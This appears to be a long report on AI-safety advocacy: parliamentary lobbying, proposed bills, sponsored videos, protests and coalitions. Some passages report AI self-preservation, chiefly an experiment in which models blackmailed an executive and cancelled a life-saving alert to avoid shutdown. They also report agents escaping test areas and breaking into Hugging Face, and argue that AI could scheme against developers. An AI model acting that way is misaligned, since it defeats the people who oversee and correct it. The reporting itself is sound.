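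One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any project with unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking, "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?" Most people will say no, but they may still think boards work well enough. It would be better to ask how the board would find out about a risk, because it can't stop something that the company's own engineers haven't noticed. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, notes reports that OpenAI's agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company realised.

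Some people also assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. García Martínez explains that it only has to infer correctly that its developer's intended strategy is not the best way to reach its goal. Advisers can raise this before anyone asks, because a listener picturing a resentful robot may never mention it. But the explanation assumes that future systems will pursue long-term goals, which a well-informed sceptic will dispute.

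García Martínez generally recommends asking questions when someone says only "That won't happen". The answer usually reveals a particular belief, which the adviser can then discuss instead of repeating the pitch.

### Later results in Britain and America

By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the statement, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. About 7% of MPs had signed, compared with about 9% of members across all the legislatures. Roughly three full-time advisers did the work in sixteen months, starting with no contacts in Parliament.

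Andrea Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to support the campaign, up from one in three a year earlier. lgonza gives a more exact 48.5%, which excludes anyone who supported the campaign before the meeting. Even if that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 signatures, so dozens of people must have signed by email or before the meeting started. Besides a better pitch, the rise could be due to AI becoming more capable, lawmakers briefed in 2025 having had another year to make up their minds, or each respectable name on the list making it safer for the next person to sign.

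lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they say so. The comparison is useful for judging how fast a small team can collect names, but the campaigns asked for commitments of very different sizes. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, which costs an MP very little, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. It also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

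On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). About 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement by May, so ControlAI seems to have kept much of its support when it asked for a ban, though some of those backing the bill may not have signed the earlier statement.

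Supporters have different goals. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, leads ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. She told Ahmed that success would mean that recognition, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". A campaigner would be right to count Berger as a vote for limits on superintelligence, but might be surprised that she also wants this investment.

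lgonza reports that in the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 people working full time had met 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. Eighteen is just over 3% of Congress. ControlAI now says it has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025, but it doesn't separate the two or say how many went on to support a ban. The total also counts a new member the same as a committee chair, who has far more influence over which bills get a hearing.

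American lawmakers were already asking about extinction in public. At a House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but called for serious federal funding of AI safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes many other concerns among the members, including federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and military AI refusing orders on moral grounds. An adviser hoping to discuss extinction with them would have had to compete with these topics for their attention. The account doesn't connect Crane's question with ControlAI or any other campaign. Many members were uneasy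 about Mythos, a powerful hacking model that Anthropic had recently announced, and that unease may be enough to explain his question.

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, used her time at the roundtable to discuss the war with Iran and AI's energy use. Five months later she was one of the original backers of a bill to ban superintelligence. Her case is a reason not to write off a lawmaker who first raises other concerns, though it is unclear why she backed the bill.

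### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair Parliament's select committees, that nations must agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should be built for good and kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails.

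The September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and that same month he promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. ControlAI could easily claim this as a victory, but its briefing of the Prime Minister's office took place under Burnham's predecessor. lgonza recorded the briefing in May, and Burnham took office in July.

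Burnham gave other reasons. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and he was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to have involved AI. Downing Street's account does not mention extinction or any campaign group. ControlAI may have helped by making the subject respectable among MPs, but no evidence so far connects its briefings to the statement. Such evidence could be a minister's recollection of a meeting or a phrase from ControlAI's drafts in government papers.

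Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* confirms that ControlAI drew up the bill and Sobel introduced it. The government has declined to support it, and Burnham's guardrails do not include a ban.

### From a signature to a law

The British government controls most of Parliament's time, so a bill from a backbencher such as Sobel rarely becomes law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes such bills as mainly a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers. Ministers hear far more from the industry than from its critics. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Campaigners can work around that imbalance by winning over backbenchers, but ministers still decide what the government will support.

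Campaigners can also try to amend a bill the government already wants to pass. In March 2026 Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed adding a "kill switch" to a cybersecurity bill, which would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment. It asked for much less than a ban, and a lawmaker could support it without believing that AI could cause human extinction, but the government rejected the idea. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government said it was still exploring narrower measures on national security.

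Drafters then have to decide what a law covers. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its capabilities, as a system able to seriously damage British security by getting round or disabling the relevant human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). This avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But a developer might learn only after building a system that it fits the definition, so the bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to a superintelligence. Much of the bill's practical effect would depend on what the government counted as a precursor.

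By early December 2026, Congress had at least five proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) and *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard).

| Proposal | Main measures | Leading sponsors |
|---|---|---|
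| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; power to block models and limit how fast their abilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent checks and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
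| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department sets safety rules | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |

Details of what a bill covers can defeat its purpose. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would apparently not have applied to that incident. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them, even internally, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

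Compromises can also lose a bill some of its supporters. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, and it had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The revised version lets stronger state laws stand, and Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking. An advocate who briefed them both on extinction risk might have convinced them without settling the argument over whether Washington or the states should write the rules.

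American tax law discourages some advocates from making the specific request that García Martínez considers so important. A charity can spend as much as it likes explaining the danger to members of Congress, but asking them to support or oppose particular legislation counts as lobbying. Many charities choose a formula that lets them spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million a year can spend $300,000 of it on lobbying. Only a quarter of that, $75,000, can go towards urging the public to contact lawmakers about a bill. Another type of nonprofit can lobby without these limits, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. A charity that avoids discussing bills as a precaution may leave a worried senator without a specific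 action to take.

A lawmaker who wants to act may also find that safety groups want different things. ControlAI asks Congress for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and refuses to support moratoriums on data centres, because it thinks they do nothing to prevent extinction. Other campaigners have made those moratoriums their main demand. A submission to the UK Parliament on the cybersecurity bill that Sobel tried to amend proposed only that companies flag incidents involving machine learning, so that the AI Security Institute could look for patterns. This would complement the kill switch, since ministers can't shut down a system they don't know about. An office with three staff is unlikely to work out by itself how such proposals fit together, so advisers could say which of the other groups' proposals they would also support, which they would oppose, and why.

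## Reaching a mass audience through video, the press and protest

Safety groups once avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They had some grounds for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the danger but also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Once the companies were racing anyway, staying quiet mostly left the public argument to others, including Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives that has reported raising more than $75 million.

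Groups that usually addressed experts had almost no audience of their own. ControlAI said in an April 2026 Washington Post article that the videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

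### Paying creators and training new ones

ControlAI pays established creators for individual videos. The Future of Life Institute awards grants instead and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. It looks for creators who already have a following, especially those who would cover AI regularly. In September 2026 its *Digital Media Accelerator* gave priority to videos about companies racing to replace people, incidents involving advanced AI, and loss of control.

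The Frame Fellowship trains online creators. Its co-founder, Akshyae Singh, had run campaigns with them and concluded that the movement lacked people who could build an audience. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) describes how 11 fellows spent eight weeks in San Francisco in early 2026 with mentors, a studio and funding. At least 60% of what they made had to be about AI's impact on society. Workplace automation counted, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly discusses AI's effects on work.

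Singh reports that the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 per piece. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts, some from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Frame Fellowship began a ten-week programme for 14 more creators in September and arranged for some of them to work with safety organisations.

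### What donors get for their money

Supporters of these programmes argue that they can reach viewers cheaply. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an early pitch, called the fellowship an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Singh projected that paying 100 creators would cost about $4–5 per thousand views, compared with $10–30 for traditional advertising.

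Views are a crude measure, because one person may watch for ten seconds and another for half an hour. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, therefore estimates how many minutes people watch and adjusts the total for quality:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" is a weight for how influential the viewers are, "fidelity" for how well the video conveys an important message, and "alignment" for how closely that message matches what the donor wants to say. Suppose a hypothetical ten-minute video costs $100,000 and gets a million views, and viewers watch a third of it on average. That is 33 minutes of viewing per dollar before weighting. An audience weight of 4, which Abramovitch gave the channel Rational Animations, raises it to 133. A weight of 12, which he gave Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber,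 raises it to 400. The ranking of channels therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how influential their viewers are.

Abramovitch estimates that good channels deliver 150–300 adjusted minutes per dollar, and that paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. The comparison favours the channels because only their minutes are weighted, although the advertising figure leaves out the cost of making the video. The data are also unreliable. One creator replied that the score for his short videos should have been 389 instead of 18, and that some podcasts on the list had bought some of their views through advertising.

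Percy objected that the analysis measures cost per view and not effectiveness, because YouTube's data do not show whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs. An organisation that pays several creators could at least give each a separate link and count how many viewers go on to write to a lawmaker.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told Frame's fellows about a video he had made on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video drew few views at first, but after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", it reached 10 million, more than everything Frame's first fellows made combined. YouTube may also have begun recommending the video for other reasons, but other creators will naturally conclude that "murder" in a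 title attracts viewers.

In the experiment, AI models learned that a fictional executive planned to replace them. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%, the lowest rate among five leading models. The word "murder" comes from a more extreme version, which Lawfare describes. The model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any that seemed unimportant. An executive became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which triggered an alert to the emergency services. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* reports that several models cancelled the alert, knowing that he would die. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would give current models such a role.

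A person who did this to a real colleague might well face a murder charge, so the word reasonably describes what happened in the story. But Kyle did not exist, and people who see a title that doesn't mention the simulation may think an AI system tried to kill someone.

The video seems to have corrected this impression quickly, but only after making it worse. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, which appears to be the video's list of sources, quotes the script with timings. Sixteen seconds in, viewers hear that an AI model "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee", which is false, and at 39 seconds they hear about the experiment. Later parts are more careful. For example, the script explains that instructions against such behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. It also says Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in 55% of cases when it believed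 the situation was real and 6.5% when it believed it was a test, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the models were only playing along. If the list's heading was the video's first title, that title was also inaccurate, because the victim was a fictional executive, not a researcher.

The correction cannot help people who never press play. If one in twenty people who saw the title clicked on it (an invented figure), 10 million views would mean that YouTube had displayed it 200 million times, 190 million of them to people who heard no explanation. The title therefore has to be accurate by itself. Spartz could have used:

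> In a Simulation, AI Let a Man Die to Save Itself

This would probably have attracted fewer viewers. But OpenAI's models really did break into Hugging Face a year later, and people who learned that the "murder" was simulated have reason to assume the break-in was too.

Spartz has since turned to stories about how superhuman AI could take over. Viewers are less likely to mistake these for news, as long as he tells them they are stories about the future.

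### Sponsors, and creators who doubt the message

Viewers can judge a sponsored video better if they know who paid for it. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that no US federal rule requires people to disclose payments for political support on social media, and that only a few states have such a rule. The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it supports to disclose that support anyway.

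The other side also pays creators. WIRED (2026) obtained sample messages from Build American AI, a group that promotes American AI development. One was written as if by a parent who had just discovered something about China, and it ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A viewer has no way to tell that the message came from a campaign. By contrast, when Rational Animations published a video made with ControlAI, it disclosed that ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, had worked on the script.

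Even when a video discloses its sponsor, viewers may not know what the presenter believes. YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* distinguishes sponsorships, which generally keep the sponsor's message separate from the content, from endorsements, which reflect the creator's own opinions. The SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI fits neither description well, because the sponsor's message was the subject of the episode, but its presenter, Hank Green, told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted to show his audience a range of views, and he had interviewed both Soares and critics of AI hype on his own channel without sponsorship.

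fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), written by a former admirer, makes the sharpest complaint about that episode. It says that the whole video was an advertisement, and that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement without the word "extinction". The video's description also omitted the word, though the linked ControlAI page used it in its first sentence. The essay makes some errors, such as denying that the statement's signatories include several Nobel laureates, when Hinton and Hassabis both signed and have both won the prize. Its complaint about the missing word is still fair. Green didn't have to discuss extinction, but once he presented the experts' statement, he should have kept its main claim.

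Green could have dealt with both problems by saying, "ControlAI paid for this episode. The experts I'm quoting are worried about human extinction. I find that hard to believe, but I think they deserve a hearing." Some sponsors would not want to pay for that, but a presenter who admits doubts may better persuade viewers who share them, and critics can't later use those doubts to embarrass the sponsor.

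A sponsor also depends on the presenter's reputation, which can change. In 2026, Scientific American reported that Green had apologised after a phrase in one of his videos made some viewers suspect a chatbot had written it. It had not, but Green was concerned about how heavily he had come to rely on AI at earlier stages of his work. The backlash was unrelated to ControlAI, but it is awkward for an organisation that chose him to warn people about AI.

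*The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat, has far more time to explain it than most online videos. Its trailer, which features Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. That figure measures the reach of the advertising, not how many people saw the film or what they thought afterwards. To estimate the film's effect on viewers, researchers could work with cinemas to survey people who had just seen it and people with tickets for the following week. Both groups would have chosen to go, so a difference in their answers would more probably come from the film.

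### Working with journalists

An organisation that pays for a video can negotiate over the script. It cannot do this with a news story, which may include its critics, but readers may trust the story more because the organisation did not control it.

Much press work happens before there is a story. In a background briefing, an expert explains a subject to a journalist, who can use the information without naming the expert. The journalist may quote the expert by name if the conversation is on the record, and agrees not to publish what the expert says if it is off the record. Newsrooms define these terms somewhat differently, so the expert and the journalist should agree on the conditions before they start. A briefing on extinction risk is most useful if it includes documents the journalist can check and the name of a serious critic to call. The expert should also offer a named spokesperson,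 because a frightening claim from an anonymous source is hard to publish and readers can easily dismiss it.

Journalists also want to know what their readers can do. After Coxon's resignation post passed 150 million views, Emily Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" She also complained that such warnings leave people anxious and unsure what to do next. A spokesperson can prepare by bringing one request for the government and one thing a reader can do that week, such as asking a representative about a particular bill.

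MIRI found that spokespeople are scarce. Ladish thinks there is now plenty of research on how AI could evade human control, but that the field lacks people who can explain it to the public. Frame has begun to address the shortage by training communicators who will work alongside researchers, but making a good video doesn't necessarily prepare someone for hostile questions on live television.

One of those questions will probably be whether the speaker is a "doomer". Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump use the word for safety advocates in general, whom they accuse of holding back American progress. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also blamed "doomers" for incendiary rhetoric after the April attack on Sam Altman's home. The label puts someone who sees a 5% risk in the same category as someone who is almost sure that everyone will die, and it suggests that both have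 given up. A spokesperson could reply:

> I don't think we're doomed, or I wouldn't be here. I think there's a serious chance that AI kills everyone if companies carry on like this, and that governments can stop it. Plenty of scientists think I'm too worried. I want the companies to have to prove those scientists right before building anything more powerful.

This works only if the speaker believes it. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster should say so and explain what could still prevent it.

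### Marches and hunger strikes

Protesters can get free news coverage, but they have to give reporters something to see. PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience (Morgan, 2026), which makes it easier for a parent or a legislator to attend its demonstrations. Some PauseAI members wanted to go further and founded Stop AI, whose activists have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and chained the doors shut.

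A hunger strike can attract attention with very few people. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who had recently left Stop AI, began one outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He went 30 days without food, taking vitamins and electrolytes. Days after he started, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began another strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protests, but neither company responded to them.

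Trazzi may nonetheless have won a concession. Stop The AI Race, the campaign he went on to lead, says its main request at DeepMind was a conditional pause, in which each company would stop frontier development if all the others did. In January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos that he would be open to one. No evidence connects his statement to the hunger strike, and agreeing to such a pause would commit Hassabis to little, since it would bind him only if every rival agreed.

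Trazzi then joined the Frame Fellowship and organised a march on 21 March 2026 past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported a turnout of "dozens" for local television. Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, the event page listed 189 people as having gone, and Singh, whose programme had trained Trazzi, claimed more than 200. People join and leave a march along the way, so these figures may all be honest, but a campaigner should claim no more than "up to about 200".

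The *New York Times* and *The Atlantic* covered the protest even though, according to Transformer, the crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages. Soares, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander all attended, and their being well known may have helped attract the coverage. Such coverage could fade once small AI protests are no longer new. Trazzi's next target was a march of 1,000 people.

### Whether the movement should broaden

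Reporters also notice who attends protests. Transformer reported seeing mostly men, nearly all of them white, carrying signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke about the chips that run AI. It argues that the movement needs ordinary members who are worried about jobs, surveillance or cyberattacks. Politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, and far more constituents worry about these issues than have studied the argument for extinction. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that such people are talking about what they feel now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

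Many advocates have feared that these concerns would push extinction off the agenda. Broadening the message can also drive away existing members. Stop AI used to march behind a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". In late 2025, its new leader, Matthew Hall, began to move away from focusing only on extinction because he thought very frightened people shut down. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, was apparently so frustrated by the change that he stormed out of a planning meeting.

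The conditional pause shows how hard it is to choose a demand that suits everyone. According to Transformer, protests built on such hedged requests "can only rally so many people". But the writer Robin Sloan joined a second march in July 2026 because of that request. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admires its elegance and says he would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD". Both could be right, since a precise demand may appeal to people who think carefully about policy but not to others.

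Organisers could keep the precise demand and welcome any reason for supporting it. Someone who fears for their job has good reason to want a pause in AI development, whatever they think about extinction. Bringing together people with different motives is fairly easy for a single march, because they only have to agree on the demand that day. It is harder in an organisation with members, who will expect a say in what it campaigns for next. If most of them joined because of their jobs, they may vote to spend the next year campaigning for redundancy pay.

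## Working with allies and staying out of party conflict

A group that fears new members will vote to change its cause can instead join a coalition, where each organisation keeps its own programme and signs only what it agrees on with the others. Safety advocates need such partners because few people consider AI their top issue. In an October 2026 *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

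Anger about AI's nearer effects is much more common. In June, *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison) described voters who blamed AI for their electricity bills and expected it to take their jobs. People with these worries want cheaper power, secure work, safer chatbots or weaker technology companies, and a government could provide all four without stopping anyone from building superintelligence. Some likely allies also distrust the advocates' main subject. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, complains that the idea of AGI is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. The institute would rather make AI a fight about power, built on issues from people's daily lives.

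### The Pro-Human Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles. The coalition behind it wrote it in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, endorsed it, as did the actors' and teachers' unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. ControlAI, PauseAI, the Seismic Foundation and Malo Bourgon of MIRI also joined.

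The signatories agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They also want powerful systems to have off switches, and independent overseers to have the authority to prohibit such systems. Other principles would stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, make developers liable for defects, and deny AI systems legal personhood. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm.

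The declaration never mentions extinction, so it includes the safety groups' main request without their main reason for it. This allows a union to support the ban because of jobs and a church to support it because of human dignity, but a senator who asks three signatories why superintelligence should be illegal may get three unrelated answers. The text also leaves out data centres, electricity bills, China and any specific legislation. It covers privacy and personal liberty but has no principle on discrimination, a central concern of civil rights groups.

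Organisations endorse general principles more readily than laws. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that some of its liability provisions needed more work before becoming policy. The number of organisations listed is also a poor measure of support. The list has well over 200 entries, but some organisations appear twice, and it includes several small music businesses and a training centre for translators. The unions and churches near the top matter far more because they have members who vote.

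The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested the principles in February by asking 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. According to the declaration's website, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. This format makes people choose, but the result depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, far fewer people chose such a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

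On 15 September the Future of Life Institute brought the coalition to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event where Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke. According to the Hindustan Times, both men attacked the power of technology "oligarchs" and called for urgent legislation to slow AI down. WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the other guests included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

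### What advocates gain

Allies add numbers to a small movement and can get it a hearing with politicians who would otherwise ignore it. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies can tell Republicans that Trump's AI policy is unpopular with religious voters and workers, as he did in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The same point would be less persuasive from a Berkeley researcher. Five days after publishing the declaration, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. That gave the Future of Life Institute a working relationship with a prominent Republican, though on a subject far from human extinction.

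Broad opposition had already won an important vote before the declaration existed. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz just after its author had criticised the safety movement for losing every major policy fight. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Safety advocates could not have produced that margin alone. But the senators were voting to keep state laws, which is much easier to agree on than the contents of a new federal law.

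### What alliances can cost

Politicians can satisfy most of the coalition without doing anything about superintelligence. As the Assembly met, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to protect households from energy costs caused by data centres. Six days after the November election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill with similar protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both bills address real complaints, but neither would make AI systems easier to control.

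Restrictions on data centres might still slow the leading companies by limiting their computing power. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. But companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Advocates who count each blocked data centre as progress on safety should check whether the same chips end up in another country.

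Allies also bring their quarrels with them. At the Assembly, Sanders said that Congress had failed on AI under both parties, and then called Trump's ignorance of the subject shameful (Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos* (2026)). A Republican whose vote the advocates need may remember only the second remark. Bannon's presence could put off Democrats in the same way. MIRI's rule against party politics covers what its own writers say, but it can't cover other people on the same platform. An organiser could prepare a reply for reporters:

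> We agree with Senator Sanders that nobody should build superintelligence now. We take no position on his view of the president. We would like the president's support. Republicans such as Senator Hawley have been pressing AI companies on safety too.

The danger of losing technical audiences is harder to assess. A computer scientist who wants a halt may not want to join a campaign whose declaration takes a position on whether AI systems could ever deserve legal rights, or says that an "influential fringe" advocates replacing humanity. But Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several other professors of computer science signed the declaration. Nobody seems to have asked researchers who did not sign whether the wording put them off. The Institute could ask a sample of them, preferably before it drafts the next declaration.

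Merve Hickok objects less to the alliance than to the money behind the fight over AI. She is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability and signed the declaration. In April she told the *Washington Post*, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, which undermined their response just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. She is probably right that the fight draws attention to the disputes its funders care about. But money cannot fully explain the polarisation, because Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight months before the first big political committee on AI was founded.

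### How the parties moved apart

In November 2025, Weigel wrote that worries about AI were widespread and belonged to neither party. In March 2026, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cited a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

Leaders were more sharply divided than voters. In the week after Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down. Trump told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that "negative forces" were bringing up the dangers. On social media he called the risks to humanity a "hoax" and people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported some guardrails but thought companies should police their own safety. The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries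 and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action, and Obama urged Democrats with presidential ambitions to develop a clear plan.

Several Republicans took a different position from Trump's. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and that John Kennedy planned a measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Even Vice President J.D. Vance said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop, though he wanted them to do so voluntarily.

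Democrats were also divided. On 14 September, Kamala Harris and other senior figures endorsed a project to rebuild the party's ties with technology companies. Its funder, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, had given money to the main political network opposing strict AI laws.

Some allies wanted a partisan fight. In July, the campaign group Guardrails urged Democrats to "own this issue" in an opinion article in Common Dreams. By the autumn, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*). This may help Democrats win elections, but if voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans will have a reason to oppose it whatever they think of the risk. Advocates can watch for this by asking supporters of both parties the same question every few months. If the gap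 between their answers grows, an organisation should choose more conservatives as speakers and spend less time at one party's events.

### The argument about China

Johnson told CNN that the United States could not put a moratorium on AI because China would overtake it. Trump's insults made this position sound weaker than it is.

1. American law binds companies in America. If they stop, Chinese developers can continue.
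2. The country with the best AI will have military and economic advantages, and more influence over any later rules. A country that has given up its lead has less to offer in negotiations.
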